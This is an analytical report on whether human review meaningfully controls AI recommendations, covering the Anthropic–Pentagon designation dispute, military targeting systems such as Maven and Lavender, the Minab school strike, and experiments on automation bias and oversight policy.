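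On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon. The majority held that the 2018 law behind the designation does not require a bad motive, and that Anthropic influences how Claude behaves by training each new version. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was aimed at subversion and deceit, not at a contractor openly enforcing limits on its product.

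A customer can reasonably refuse a supplier whose terms it dislikes, but the designation also bars other companies from using Claude in their work for the department. Henderson objected partly because this gives the next AI company a strong reason to accept the Pentagon's terms.

The designation still stands, but the dispute continues. In August a federal court in California set aside a separate designation made under a narrower law. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full Washington appeals court to rehear its case, arguing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive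 in three major cases since 2018.

Trump's June order applies the Pentagon's position across national security agencies. It requires them to ensure that no company can disable an AI system they depend on, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. Agencies may grant exceptions of up to a year. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen and Horowitz connect the contract rule with the Anthropic case.

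Claude was reportedly part of Maven, a Pentagon system that recommends targets to officers. Anthropic's limits ruled out lethal autonomous warfare but would have let the military keep using Claude in this advisory role, which neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon disputed.

### Allied and international positions

Other governments and organisations use different words for the human role, and their rules differ in whether they reach software that only advises.

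| Position | What it calls for | Reaches advisory systems? |
|---|---|---|
| UK policy | "Context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets | The phrase doesn't, but Britain's wider defence AI rules do |
| NATO principles, 2021 | "Appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility | Yes |
| Political Declaration on military AI, 2023 | Senior oversight of high-consequence uses, and training to reduce automation bias | Yes |
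| International Committee of the Red Cross | Software that supports human legal judgments without replacing them | Yes |
| US, British and French nuclear pledge, 2022 | Human control of actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Yes, if they help inform the decision |
| US–China nuclear statement, 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Not clearly |
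| Geneva agreement, November 2026 | Negotiators to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons | Probably not |

The Political Declaration, a US initiative that more than 50 states have endorsed, addresses the problem of advisory software most directly. It calls on militaries to train the people who use or approve AI to understand its limits, and it names automation bias as a risk. But it isn't legally binding, and training may not be enough, since Skitka's students still showed automation bias after a warning.

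The Red Cross goes further on how people should work with the software, arguing that commanders need enough time and information to assess an output because international law makes it their duty to judge an attack. The officer with 90 seconds would have trouble meeting that standard.

The nuclear pledges differ in whether they cover the information behind a launch decision. Suppose software wrongly reports 200 incoming missiles and a president has ten minutes to respond. The president would still make the decision, as the US–China statement requires, but based on a false alarm. The 2022 pledge also covers actions that inform the decision, so it would require human control over the warning. A 2024 US framework had similar language, but it accompanied a Biden memorandum that Trump's June order rescinded along with its "associated guidance". The Senate's proposed ban would restore a limit on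 the launch decision but not on the information behind it.

The Geneva agreement came on 21 November after 13 years of discussion. According to the news site The Science Diplomat, experts have two years to draft the rules, and governments haven't settled whether the rules will be binding. Forty-two states had called in 2025 for "meaningful human control", while the United States favoured a slower path to a nonbinding agreement. The talks concern weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. A military could therefore avoid the new rules by having an officer approve each target its software recommends, even if the officer spends only a few seconds on each.

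## How much judgment do people exercise over AI-recommended targets?

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18C Hornet, killing three crew members. Patriot tracks incoming missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. Its software had classified one plane as a ballistic missile and the other as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The crew that hit the Tornado had 60 seconds to decide whether a fast-approaching dot was a bomber returning from Baghdad or an Iraqi missile, according to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004).

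The crews had little to check the software against. Friendly aircraft carry a transponder that answers a coded radio signal, but the Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory body, found that this identification system "performed very poorly". According to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report, US Central Command, which ran the war, blamed a faulty transponder on the Tornado and concluded that the crew had followed procedure. Radar planes were tracking friendly aircraft and could in theory have told the batteries to hold fire, but the batteries had little or no contact with those planes, according to MIT Technology Review.

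The Defense Science Board did not have enough data to establish the exact causes, but it concluded that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks better than this war, and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. Nine Iraqi missiles threatened the areas Patriot was defending, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had mistaken one flight in 1,000 for a missile, it would have raised 41 false alarms alongside nine correct ones, so 82% of its missile warnings would have been wrong.

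Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, similarly argued in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that almost any aircraft in the sky had to be friendly because the coalition controlled the airspace. Knowing this would have helped a crew only if they already doubted that the dot on their screen was a missile.

Trusting the software had worked well against real missiles. Patriot crews engaged all nine, and none caused damage. The board still recommended giving operators more control, which it said would require new software, displays and training. It also wanted better identification and communication links. Without these, operators with more control would still have had little basis for overruling the software.

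### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and its sister publication Local Call described a system called Lavender that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. The article, by Yuval Abraham, relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. Lavender had identified 37,000 alleged Hamas targets, according to a Guardian report that UPI (2024) summarised.

According to Longreads (2024), the army gave officers sweeping approval early in the war to adopt Lavender's lists without requiring them to examine the underlying intelligence. One officer said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp", and typically spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, just to check that the person was male. The army allegedly gave this approval knowing that about 10% of the system's markings were errors.

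If both figures are right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly marked. Checking the sex of those 3,700 would have caught few of the errors if most of them were men. One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could check all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or five weeks of full-time work, compared with about nine years at half an hour each.

In a response to The Guardian, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected the account and denied using AI to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people eligible for attack. IDF directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and its procedures require an individual assessment of the expected civilian harm.

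The two accounts overlap more than the denial suggests. Both describe software that combines intelligence on suspected militants and that analysts use to identify targets. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) adds that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. The accounts differ on whether the software predicts who is a militant and on how carefully people check its output. Calling the software a database doesn't resolve either point, because officers can treat a database entry as a decision.

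The IDF's reply about checking also describes what its rules require, whereas the officers described what they did. Both could be accurate, just as Detroit police made wrongful arrests despite a rule against arresting people on a face match alone. But this doesn't fully reconcile the two accounts, because the officers said the army had approved the shortcut.

Outsiders can't fully verify the claims without access to the IDF's systems, as *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes. The analysis, published by the British defence think tank RUSI about nine months into the war, judged that the evidence suggested AI was used more for speed than for accuracy. The 20-second and 10% figures still depend on anonymous accounts, and one officer's habit doesn't show how long others took.

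### What Maven does

The US military's best-known targeting software is Maven Smart System, built by Palantir. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) uses it as the main example of a military decision-support system. Such a system links imagery, sensor readings, intelligence reports, weather and the positions of friendly forces in a shared, constantly updated database. It can then show an officer the likely threats, rank them and suggest which unit should attack each one. Once the officer decides, it can prepare and send the order. Directive 3000.09's review of autonomous weapons doesn't cover this kind of software.

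Maven's reputation rests largely on a comparison of staff numbers. In 2022 the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used it to do with 20 people the targeting work that had taken 2,000 in Iraq in 2003. The comparison doesn't show how many targets were correct or how thoroughly anyone checked them. It was still persuasive, and Maven had 20,000 active users by 2025. Every US combatant command had licences by early 2026.

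Recent accuracy figures are scarce. Air Force Times reports that, in Pentagon data published in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The software has probably improved since then, and recognising objects is only one of its functions.

The 2026 war with Iran was a much larger test. The military confirmed using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift data, according to Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026). Anthropic's Claude, used within Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, The Decoder reports. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign as head of Central Command, said in March that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot.

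### The Minab school strike

On 28 February, the first day of the war, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian state media reported that 168 people were killed, most of them children, while a United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157 deaths.

The evidence that the missile was American is strong. A preliminary military inquiry found the United States responsible for a Tomahawk strike on the school, according to The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* (2026). The UN mission concluded in September that the school was the intended point of impact and that the missile had not strayed from the Revolutionary Guard compound nearby. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The White House and State Department rejected its report, and the government has neither directly accepted responsibility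 nor released the Pentagon's findings, according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026).

News reports also agree that the main intelligence failure was that US databases still listed the building as an Iranian military site after it had become a school. According to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times investigation, an analyst had flagged changes there in 2019, but the note was missed, partly because the military's systems did not share information. Egypt Independent reports that an official told reporters the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps.

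AI's role is much less certain. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. That is plausible, but it was not a finding of the inquiry. Nobody has published who reviewed the target, how long they spent, or what they could see.

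Even if Maven recommended the site, it may only have repeated an error that human planners would have made anyway. NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake in 1999, before Maven existed. Alternatively, AI may have raised the pace of the campaign until nobody had time to look for recent evidence about an old target. If so, the AI contributed to the deaths even though the bad information came from a database maintained by humans. Publishing the time spent on the target would help distinguish these explanations.

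Witnesses warned Congress on 16 September that human approval may not be enough for control, because AI is taking a greater role in identifying and recommending targets and leaves people less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Their concern extended beyond weapons that attack on their own. The testimony was a general warning and doesn't establish what happened at Minab. In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) was still proposing what legislators should ask the Pentagon about AI targeting and its protections for civilians.

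### When approval cannot include verification

Simple arithmetic can show whether reviewers have enough time, even without knowing how conscientious they are:

$$\text{minutes per recommendation} = \frac{60 \times \text{staff} \times \text{hours per shift} \times \text{share of shift spent on review}}{\text{recommendations per day}}$$

Suppose 20 people, as in the Maven comparison, each work one 12-hour shift a day and together receive 1,000 recommendations a day, as reported for the start of the Iran war. This is only an illustration, because the number of reviewers in that war is not public. If they only reviewed recommendations, each recommendation would get 14.4 minutes of one person's time. If they spent a quarter of their time on review and the rest on following the battle, assigning aircraft and coordinating with other units, each would get 3.6 minutes.

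Now suppose a proper check takes one person 30 minutes: ten minutes to find and study a recent image, ten to search other records for signs of civilian use, and ten to estimate the harm to people nearby. The table is based on the same 12-hour shifts and the assumption that staff spend a quarter of each on review.

| Staff | Recommendations per day | Time for each | Enough for the 30-minute check? |
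|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 120 | 30 minutes | Just enough |
| 20 | 1,000 | 3.6 minutes | No |
| 20 | 5,000 | 43 seconds | No |
| 167 | 1,000 | 30 minutes | Just enough |

On these assumptions, a team of 20 can fully check at most 120 targets a day. If it receives more, it must reject some unread, leave some for later or approve some without the full check. At the 20 seconds per target alleged for Lavender, one officer could approve 540 targets in three hours.

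The calculation gives an average, and a sensible team would spend longer on doubtful targets than on a missile launcher in an empty desert. The team may also have checked many targets before the war began, which would make 1,000 in a day more manageable. But a check done years ago would not prevent a strike on a building that has since become a school.

Having 30 minutes doesn't guarantee a useful check either. An officer who spent that time rereading the outdated database would still have concluded that the Minab building was a military site. Another minute would also have helped the Patriot crews little without a working link to someone who knew where the friendly planes were.

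### Experiments with simulated targets

Experiments can show how people respond to targeting advice when researchers know the right answer. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. In this judge-advisor experiment, some participants received a suggestion that the researchers attributed to either a human analyst or an AI system.

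Participants with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little more knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. People were also more likely to defer when the task was harder or the adviser was described as highly competent.

This could be a problem for militaries that rely on training to prevent over-reliance on AI. A short introduction to AI might lead sceptical recruits to trust it too much. The study doesn't prove that it would, because it compared people who already differed in their knowledge rather than testing the same people before and after training.

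*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) simulated decisions to strike. Participants briefly saw images of enemies and civilians, then had to identify one of them from memory and decide whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their decisions in most cases, and their accuracy fell substantially. When it agreed, they became more confident, although its agreement contained no information.

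Some of that deference was reasonable, because the participants didn't know the advice was random and could no longer check the image. An officer with 3.6 minutes and no recent photograph would be in much the same position. The experiment is therefore a better guide to how people approve recommendations they can't verify than to what they do when they have good evidence in front of them.

Neither study tested soldiers making real targeting decisions. Trained officers could be more careful because they may know the limits of their sensors, have colleagues to consult and expect to answer for a wrongful killing. But they may also be tired, under fire or under orders to work faster, and so defer to the AI more than a volunteer at a computer would. The studies show that lay people can abandon correct judgments about life and death because of worthless advice, but not how often officers do so.

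### Using the time that AI saves

The military argument for AI is that faster analysis gives people more time to think. Cooper said AI could do in seconds work that used to take hours and sometimes days. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco apply the argument to air operations, where planning a day's sorties takes 72 hours and separate units keep much of the necessary data in their own slides and spreadsheets. They argue that software could shorten the planning while preserving quality and human judgment, although it would bring new risks.

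Suppose a team has six hours before a target moves. If assembling the evidence takes five hours, the team has one hour to check it. If software assembles the evidence in ten minutes, the team has five hours and 50 minutes. But if commanders have the team process six targets one after another in those six hours, it has 50 minutes to check the evidence for each, ten minutes less than it had for one target without the software.

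Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's public case for AI emphasises competition with rivals. *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (Lee, 2026) reports that he told senators "We absolutely have to stay ahead" and named targeting cycles among the areas where AI gives an advantage. A commander facing an equally fast enemy might have good reason to use the time AI saves for more strikes, but that would still leave less time for judgment on each one.

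*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that early American use of AI targeting in Somalia reduced civilian harm. Harm increased when the military introduced the technology, but the timing alone doesn't show that AI caused the increase.

Central Command's response to Minab is a better example of using speed to verify targets. It worked with Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office on dozens of changes, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report. Maven can now reassess old intelligence, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is civilian. Central Command also strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike. A warning about a converted school would give a reviewer who has only a few minutes a reason to stop. But Maven still can't correct the military's authoritative databases,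 so someone has to fix the record before another planner relies on it.

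## Does advisory status itself change how far people defer?

Military officers may reject Maven's recommendations, just as bail judges may reject those of a risk tool. Rules that rely on this freedom are based on the assumption that it makes people defer less, or at least more carefully. Very few experiments have tested this directly.

A clean test would randomly assign people to four groups with the same evidence, time and pay. Three groups would see the same outputs. For the first, the output would be binding. For the second, it would be the default, already entered on the form and final unless the person changed it. The third would get it as optional advice beside a blank form. The fourth would work without any output, to show what people decide on their own. The outputs would have to include known errors, because an overall rate of agreement doesn't show whether the outputs people reject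 are the wrong ones.

Suppose the system gives a yes-or-no answer in 100 cases and is right in 80 of them.

| Invented result | Right outputs followed | Wrong outputs followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 80 |
| Optional, and people often spot errors | 76 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 86 |
| Optional, and people just follow less | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 68 |

People in the last row override the system 20 times, compared with 14 in the row above, and get 18 fewer cases right. Real results can resemble the last row. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment with an AI that was right 75% of the time, participants overrode 28% of its correct advice and 39% of its incorrect advice. If every override of incorrect advice had produced the right answer, participants would have been right 64% of the time. Richer displays of the advice changed how often people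 followed it, but didn't help them tell good advice from bad.

Experiments with all three arrangements are hard to find. The two closest experiments each include two of the arrangements, and neither tested professionals at their own work.

### Binding or adjustable

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, compared binding recommendations with defaults that participants could change. They asked 292 people, most of them students in Zurich, to predict American high-school students' percentile ranks in a national maths test from nine facts about each student, such as favourite subject and family background. Participants chose whether to receive recommendations from a statistical model or from another person, knowing that the two were equally accurate on average. For 108 participants, the recommendation automatically became their answer. The other 184 saw it filled in as their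 answer and could change it as much as they liked.

People who could change the recommendation did so 63% of the time. But their final predictions were off by 18.0 percentiles on average, compared with 17.4 when the recommendation was binding. They changed the recommendations with the largest errors slightly less often than the rest (60% against 64%), and when they did change them, they made smaller adjustments (9.6 percentiles against 11.3).

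The task gave participants little chance to do better. They saw the same nine facts as the model, so they couldn't tell a student who did far better than those facts suggest from any other student with the same profile. From their position the errors were close to random, and Schemmer and colleagues' distinction between random and systematic errors implies that nobody could have learned to spot them. The experiment is good evidence that being allowed to correct a system doesn't make people able to correct it. It is much weaker evidence about people who have information the model lacks, such as a nurse who can look at the patient.

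Being able to adjust the model's answer also made people more comfortable with it. They chose the model over the human adviser 73% of the time, up from 66%, and their confidence in their predictions rose from 41 to 48 out of 100, although the predictions were slightly worse.

### A number shown or already filled in

Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, made the other comparison in 2019, between a default and optional advice. They recruited 1,156 people online to estimate the chance that a defendant would miss court or be arrested before trial, and 732 to estimate the chance that a borrower would default. Each person saw 40 profiles. One randomly chosen group saw a risk model's prediction next to the profile. A second saw the same prediction with the matching answer already selected, and a third saw no prediction. Green and Chen scored each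 answer with

$$\text{score} = 1 - (\text{prediction} - \text{outcome})^2$$

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who gives a 50% risk always scores 0.75.

| Average score | Defendants | Borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| People without the prediction | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| People shown it as advice | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Risk model alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

Scores in the pre-filled group did not differ significantly from those in the advice group, for defendants or for borrowers. Each of these groups had between 124 and 200 people, so a small difference could have gone undetected. One group might also have deferred more than the other but been about as accurate, if the gains from following more good predictions offset the losses from following more bad ones.

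Neither arrangement led people to rely more on the model when its prediction was better. When assessing defendants, people who saw the prediction as advice relied on it less when it was better. Here too, whether a prediction turned out better depended partly on luck that nobody could have foreseen.

### How a little control increases use

Letting people depart from a system can make them use it more. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) used the same kind of maths-test task and told participants that the model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Before they started, participants chose whether to be paid according to their own 20 forecasts or the model's. The groups differed in how much they could change the model's forecasts if they chose them.

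| Permitted changes to the model's forecasts | First study (288 people): chose the model | Second study (816 people): chose the model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 47% |
| Any change, but to only 10 of the 20 | 73% | Not tested |
| Up to 10 percentiles each | 76% | 71% |
| Up to 5 percentiles each | Not tested | 71% |
| Up to 2 percentiles each | Not tested | 68% |

Participants who could move each forecast by at most two percentiles had almost no control over it, since the forecasts were typically wrong by 17.5 percentiles. They moved the forecasts by only 1.33 percentiles on average. Yet nearly as many people chose to use the forecasts under this limit as under a limit of ten percentiles.

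Participants who could adjust the model did better than those who couldn't, because more of them used it and it was more accurate than they were. This is encouraging for a hospital trying to persuade doctors to use sound software. But the experiment measured people's willingness to use a model, not their success at catching its mistakes, and being able to adjust an unsound model could make people more willing to use it too. Describing a tool as advisory may therefore increase its total influence.

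The first study also had a group who saw each of the model's forecasts and could use it however they liked, which is the closest to ordinary advice. Their answers were 8.2 percentiles from the model's on average, compared with 18.7 for people who made forecasts without seeing the model's.

### Firmer and softer advice

Other experiments vary how much of the work the software does. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, had 56 engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. One aid only diagnosed faults, a second also recommended repairs, and a third carried out the repairs once the student confirmed. Automation bias appeared with all three aids.

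Manzey and colleagues review earlier studies with conflicting results. In a simulation of aircraft icing, wrong information from an aid harmed pilots' performance more when the aid recommended an action than when it only described the icing. In another experiment, people spent more time checking an aid that would act unless they vetoed it than one that only recommended actions. That is surprising if advisory status encourages care, but the veto had a fixed time window, so the two groups worked under different time pressure.

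Softer wording may not help people tell good advice from poor either. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) compared advice that recommended a treatment, listed options to consider or listed options to avoid. Advice about what to avoid had the least effect overall, but when the AI wrongly warned against good plans, the share of participants choosing them fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. For both softer forms, the size of the shift did not differ significantly between good and poor advice. There were only three cases of each, so this is suggestive at most.

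A warning that the aid could be wrong also did little to protect Skitka's students. Only one student with the aid followed none of its six wrong instructions, and 23% followed all six. All of them had been warned, so her study can't show how much worse they would have done without the warning.

### Advice that fits a prejudice

People with discretion can also use it unevenly. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc describe one form of this, "selective adherence", in which people follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. In their experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023, participants did not follow an algorithm more than a human expert who gave the same advice. One experiment found selective adherence to both human and algorithmic advice. They did not find it again among civil servants they tested soon after a national scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits,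 possibly because the scandal had made the civil servants more alert to discrimination.

Green and Chen found a related pattern when they measured the risk model's influence on a scale like the weight of advice, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). When the model predicted a higher risk than people typically gave without it, its influence was 0.50 for black defendants and 0.12 for white ones. Participants were free to reject any prediction, but they followed these higher predictions much less when the defendant was white.

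The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested overseers more directly in a 2025 experiment with human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The professionals were as likely to follow an AI that discriminated as one programmed to be fair. In later interviews, participants put their companies' interests ahead of fairness. A reviewer who sees one applicant at a time may also be unable to notice a pattern that appears only across hundreds of decisions.

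### The screeners who resisted faulty scores

The best counter-example comes from child protection in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there screen reports of abuse and neglect and decide which families to investigate. Software gives them a score for how likely a child is to be removed from home within two years. For a time, a technical fault made it show wrong scores in some cases. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova reported in 2020 that screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

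Unlike the laboratory studies, this evidence comes from professionals making real decisions. They didn't catch every error, and the faulty scores weren't assigned at random, so those cases may have been easier to judge than the others.

The screeners had the same formal authority as the participants who could adjust the maths forecasts. But they also had their own evidence, including what the caller had said, so they could notice when a score didn't fit the family. This evidence probably explains more of the difference than expertise does. The comparison also suggests that the legal label on an output matters less than whether the reviewer has information the software lacks.

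### Why agreeing can be the safer choice

A reviewer may suspect that the software is wrong and still agree with it. One reason is effort. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models a person who can accept the AI's answer or work the case out alone. In simplified form, if $b$ is what a correct decision is worth to that person, the person accepts when

$$P(\text{AI right}) \times b \geq P(\text{person right}) \times b - \text{cost of effort}$$

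Suppose a caseworker would be right 90% of the time and the AI 85%. A correct decision is worth 20 units to the caseworker, and the effort of working out a case subtracts 2. Accepting the AI's answer is worth 17 units and working out the case is worth 16, so the caseworker accepts despite being the better judge. If a correct decision were worth 60 units, accepting would be worth 51 and working out the case 52, so the caseworker would work it out.

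On this model, making people answer for their accuracy should reduce deference. Consistent with this, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found in 2000 that people they held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors. Paying people for accuracy seems to have less effect on deference. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), payment made participants more willing to withhold judgment, with or without advice, but advice reduced that willingness by about as much as it did without payment.

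Accountability can also increase deference, because people may expect more blame for a mistake made against advice than for one made in line with it. Albright explains Kentucky's bail decisions this way, arguing that a recommendation protects a judge from blame. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) models a recommendation as a default that carries a penalty for leaving it, for instance when a doctor fears the consequences of deviating.

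Doctors have some reason for that fear. In a 2025 experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, mock jurors considered a radiologist who had missed an abnormality on a scan. They were more likely to side with the patient if an AI had detected the abnormality than if the AI had missed it too, even though the radiologist's mistake was the same in both versions.

An invented case shows how this could change treatment. A radiologist examines a spot that the AI flagged and, taking the flag into account, thinks there is a 2% chance that it is cancer. The time and trouble of ordering another scan count as 1.5 units of harm to the radiologist. Missing a cancer would count as 60 units if no record of the AI's flag existed, but 100 if a lawyer could show the flag to a jury.

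| | Expected cost of dismissing the spot | Cost of another scan | Cheaper choice for the radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| No record of the flag | 2% × 60 = 1.2 | 1.5 | Dismiss |
| Flag on record | 2% × 100 = 2.0 | 1.5 | Scan |

The radiologist's medical opinion is the same in both rows. The extra scan will sometimes find a cancer, but across thousands of patients it will also mean many needless tests, and the hospital's records will show a doctor agreeing with the AI. Mock jurors who read a short description may not react as a real jury would, and a doctor may overestimate the risk of a lawsuit. The experiment measured only jurors' reactions, so it supports the claim about jurors but doesn't show how large the effect on doctors is.

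### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, this person absorbs the blame and so protects the system and the organisation behind it.

Detroit's arrest of Robert Williams fits part of this description. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, recounts that the technology companies involved blamed the people who had handled the investigation. The police chief told *60 Minutes* that the cause was "[s]loppy, sloppy investigative work", not a failure of facial recognition. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer, who hadn't chosen the software. The chief thought the software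 was usually wrong when used alone.

The investigation was sloppy, so the operators were partly at fault. Jovchevski and colleagues link weak automation bias, where a person never consults easily available evidence, with negligence by the operator. A fair inquiry would examine both the detective's failure to check and the chief's decision to give detectives a tool that needed so much checking. A rule that assigns the decision to a human makes it easier to question the detective's conduct than the chief's.

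Organisations can also describe the same tool in two ways. Austria's public employment service used an algorithm to help decide what support to give job seekers. Green reports that the service praised the algorithm as objective and precise, but called it only a "second opinion" when critics objected.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Green, then at the University of Michigan, examined 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and other policies on government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasised human discretion and seven called for "meaningful" human input. His argument against them runs as follows:

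1. These policies depend on people noticing and correcting an algorithm's mistakes.
2. Most research suggests that people can't do this reliably, even with training, explanations and full authority to disagree.
3. The promise of human review nevertheless reassures officials and the public, so agencies adopt tools they should have improved or rejected.
4. When a tool causes harm, the blame falls on front-line staff instead of the leaders and companies responsible for it.

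Green thinks the job of checking an algorithm's predictions is badly designed. Agencies usually buy an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to identify its bad predictions, which is harder than making a prediction from scratch. He finds a similar contradiction in *Loomis*. The court allowed the use of COMPAS partly because the score had not changed the sentence, but a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences.

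He wants to put the burden of proof on the agency, without concluding that algorithms should run alone or that governments should give them up. Before using an algorithm in high-stakes decisions, the agency would have to publish evidence that the tool suits the task, that staff can oversee it in the way proposed, and that decisions improve as a result. Researchers would test the arrangement on lay people first and then on practitioners. The public or an elected body would have to approve the plan, much as the city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, votes on surveillance technology. The agency would also have to keep monitoring how its staff used the tool.

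Green would ban some uses however accurate the tool was. For the rest, Green's starting point depends on how much individual judgment the decision needs and how much the agency can trust the algorithm.

| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm used where research shows a benefit | Only people |
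| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm used where research shows a benefit |

Most of the rules now in force require much less than a trial showing that overseers catch a system's errors. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, for example, requires that overseers be able to understand and override the system.

### How well the premises hold up

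The second premise is right about many settings but too sweeping. Trained doctors in Qazi and colleagues' trial did markedly worse when ChatGPT's advice contained errors, though they were free to ignore it. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence and human help would have been most valuable. The AI got 76 of them wrong, and seeing its outputs led people to adopt its incorrect answers more often than not.

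But in Green's experiment with Chen, the only facts people had that the algorithm lacked were the defendants' race and gender. The experiment therefore can't rule out useful oversight by people who have better evidence of their own. Allegheny County's screeners resisted many faulty scores, though Green gives them only half a sentence. The dermatology physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study rejected most wrong answers whose citations looked unhelpful. A better version of the premise would be that people are poor overseers when they can only review the information the algorithm has already used.

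There is less evidence for the third premise. Officials do defend tools by pointing to human review. Allegheny County claimed that its tool had "few, if any, unintended adverse effects" because staff used their discretion, and the Wisconsin court reasoned similarly in *Loomis*. *Humanwashing* (2026) calls a typical definition of "human in the loop" "sufficiently vague as to be practically meaningless", which makes the phrase easy to use for reassurance. But none of this shows that an agency would have dropped a bad tool if it hadn't been able to promise human review.

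*Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) comes closer to testing the reassurance itself. In its experiment, people chose between hiring processes that differed in several ways, including their stated error rates.

| Change to the hiring process | Rise in the chance that people chose it |
|---|---|
| A human decides after AI suggestions, instead of AI deciding alone | 28.7 percentage points |
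| Errors fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 points |
| Applicants can appeal | 15.6 points |
| Applicants can opt out | 12.9 points |
| The system undergoes a bias audit | 6.8 points |

This evidence supports both Green and his critics. Having a human decision-maker raised a process's appeal about as much as removing two-thirds of its errors, so an employer could win acceptance by adding a person and leaving the errors in place. The audit, which might reveal a fault, raised the appeal least.

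However, participants could see the error rates and still preferred a human decision. They may have reasons other than accuracy, such as wanting someone to argue with or someone to take responsibility. If so, oversight that catches few errors isn't necessarily a sham. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, objects that debates about oversight focus on the professional using the system, and asks whether the person subject to the decision can still understand and question it. A reviewer who hears the applicant's side gives them some opportunity to do so, but one who just clicks "approve" doesn't, even if the applicant believes otherwise.

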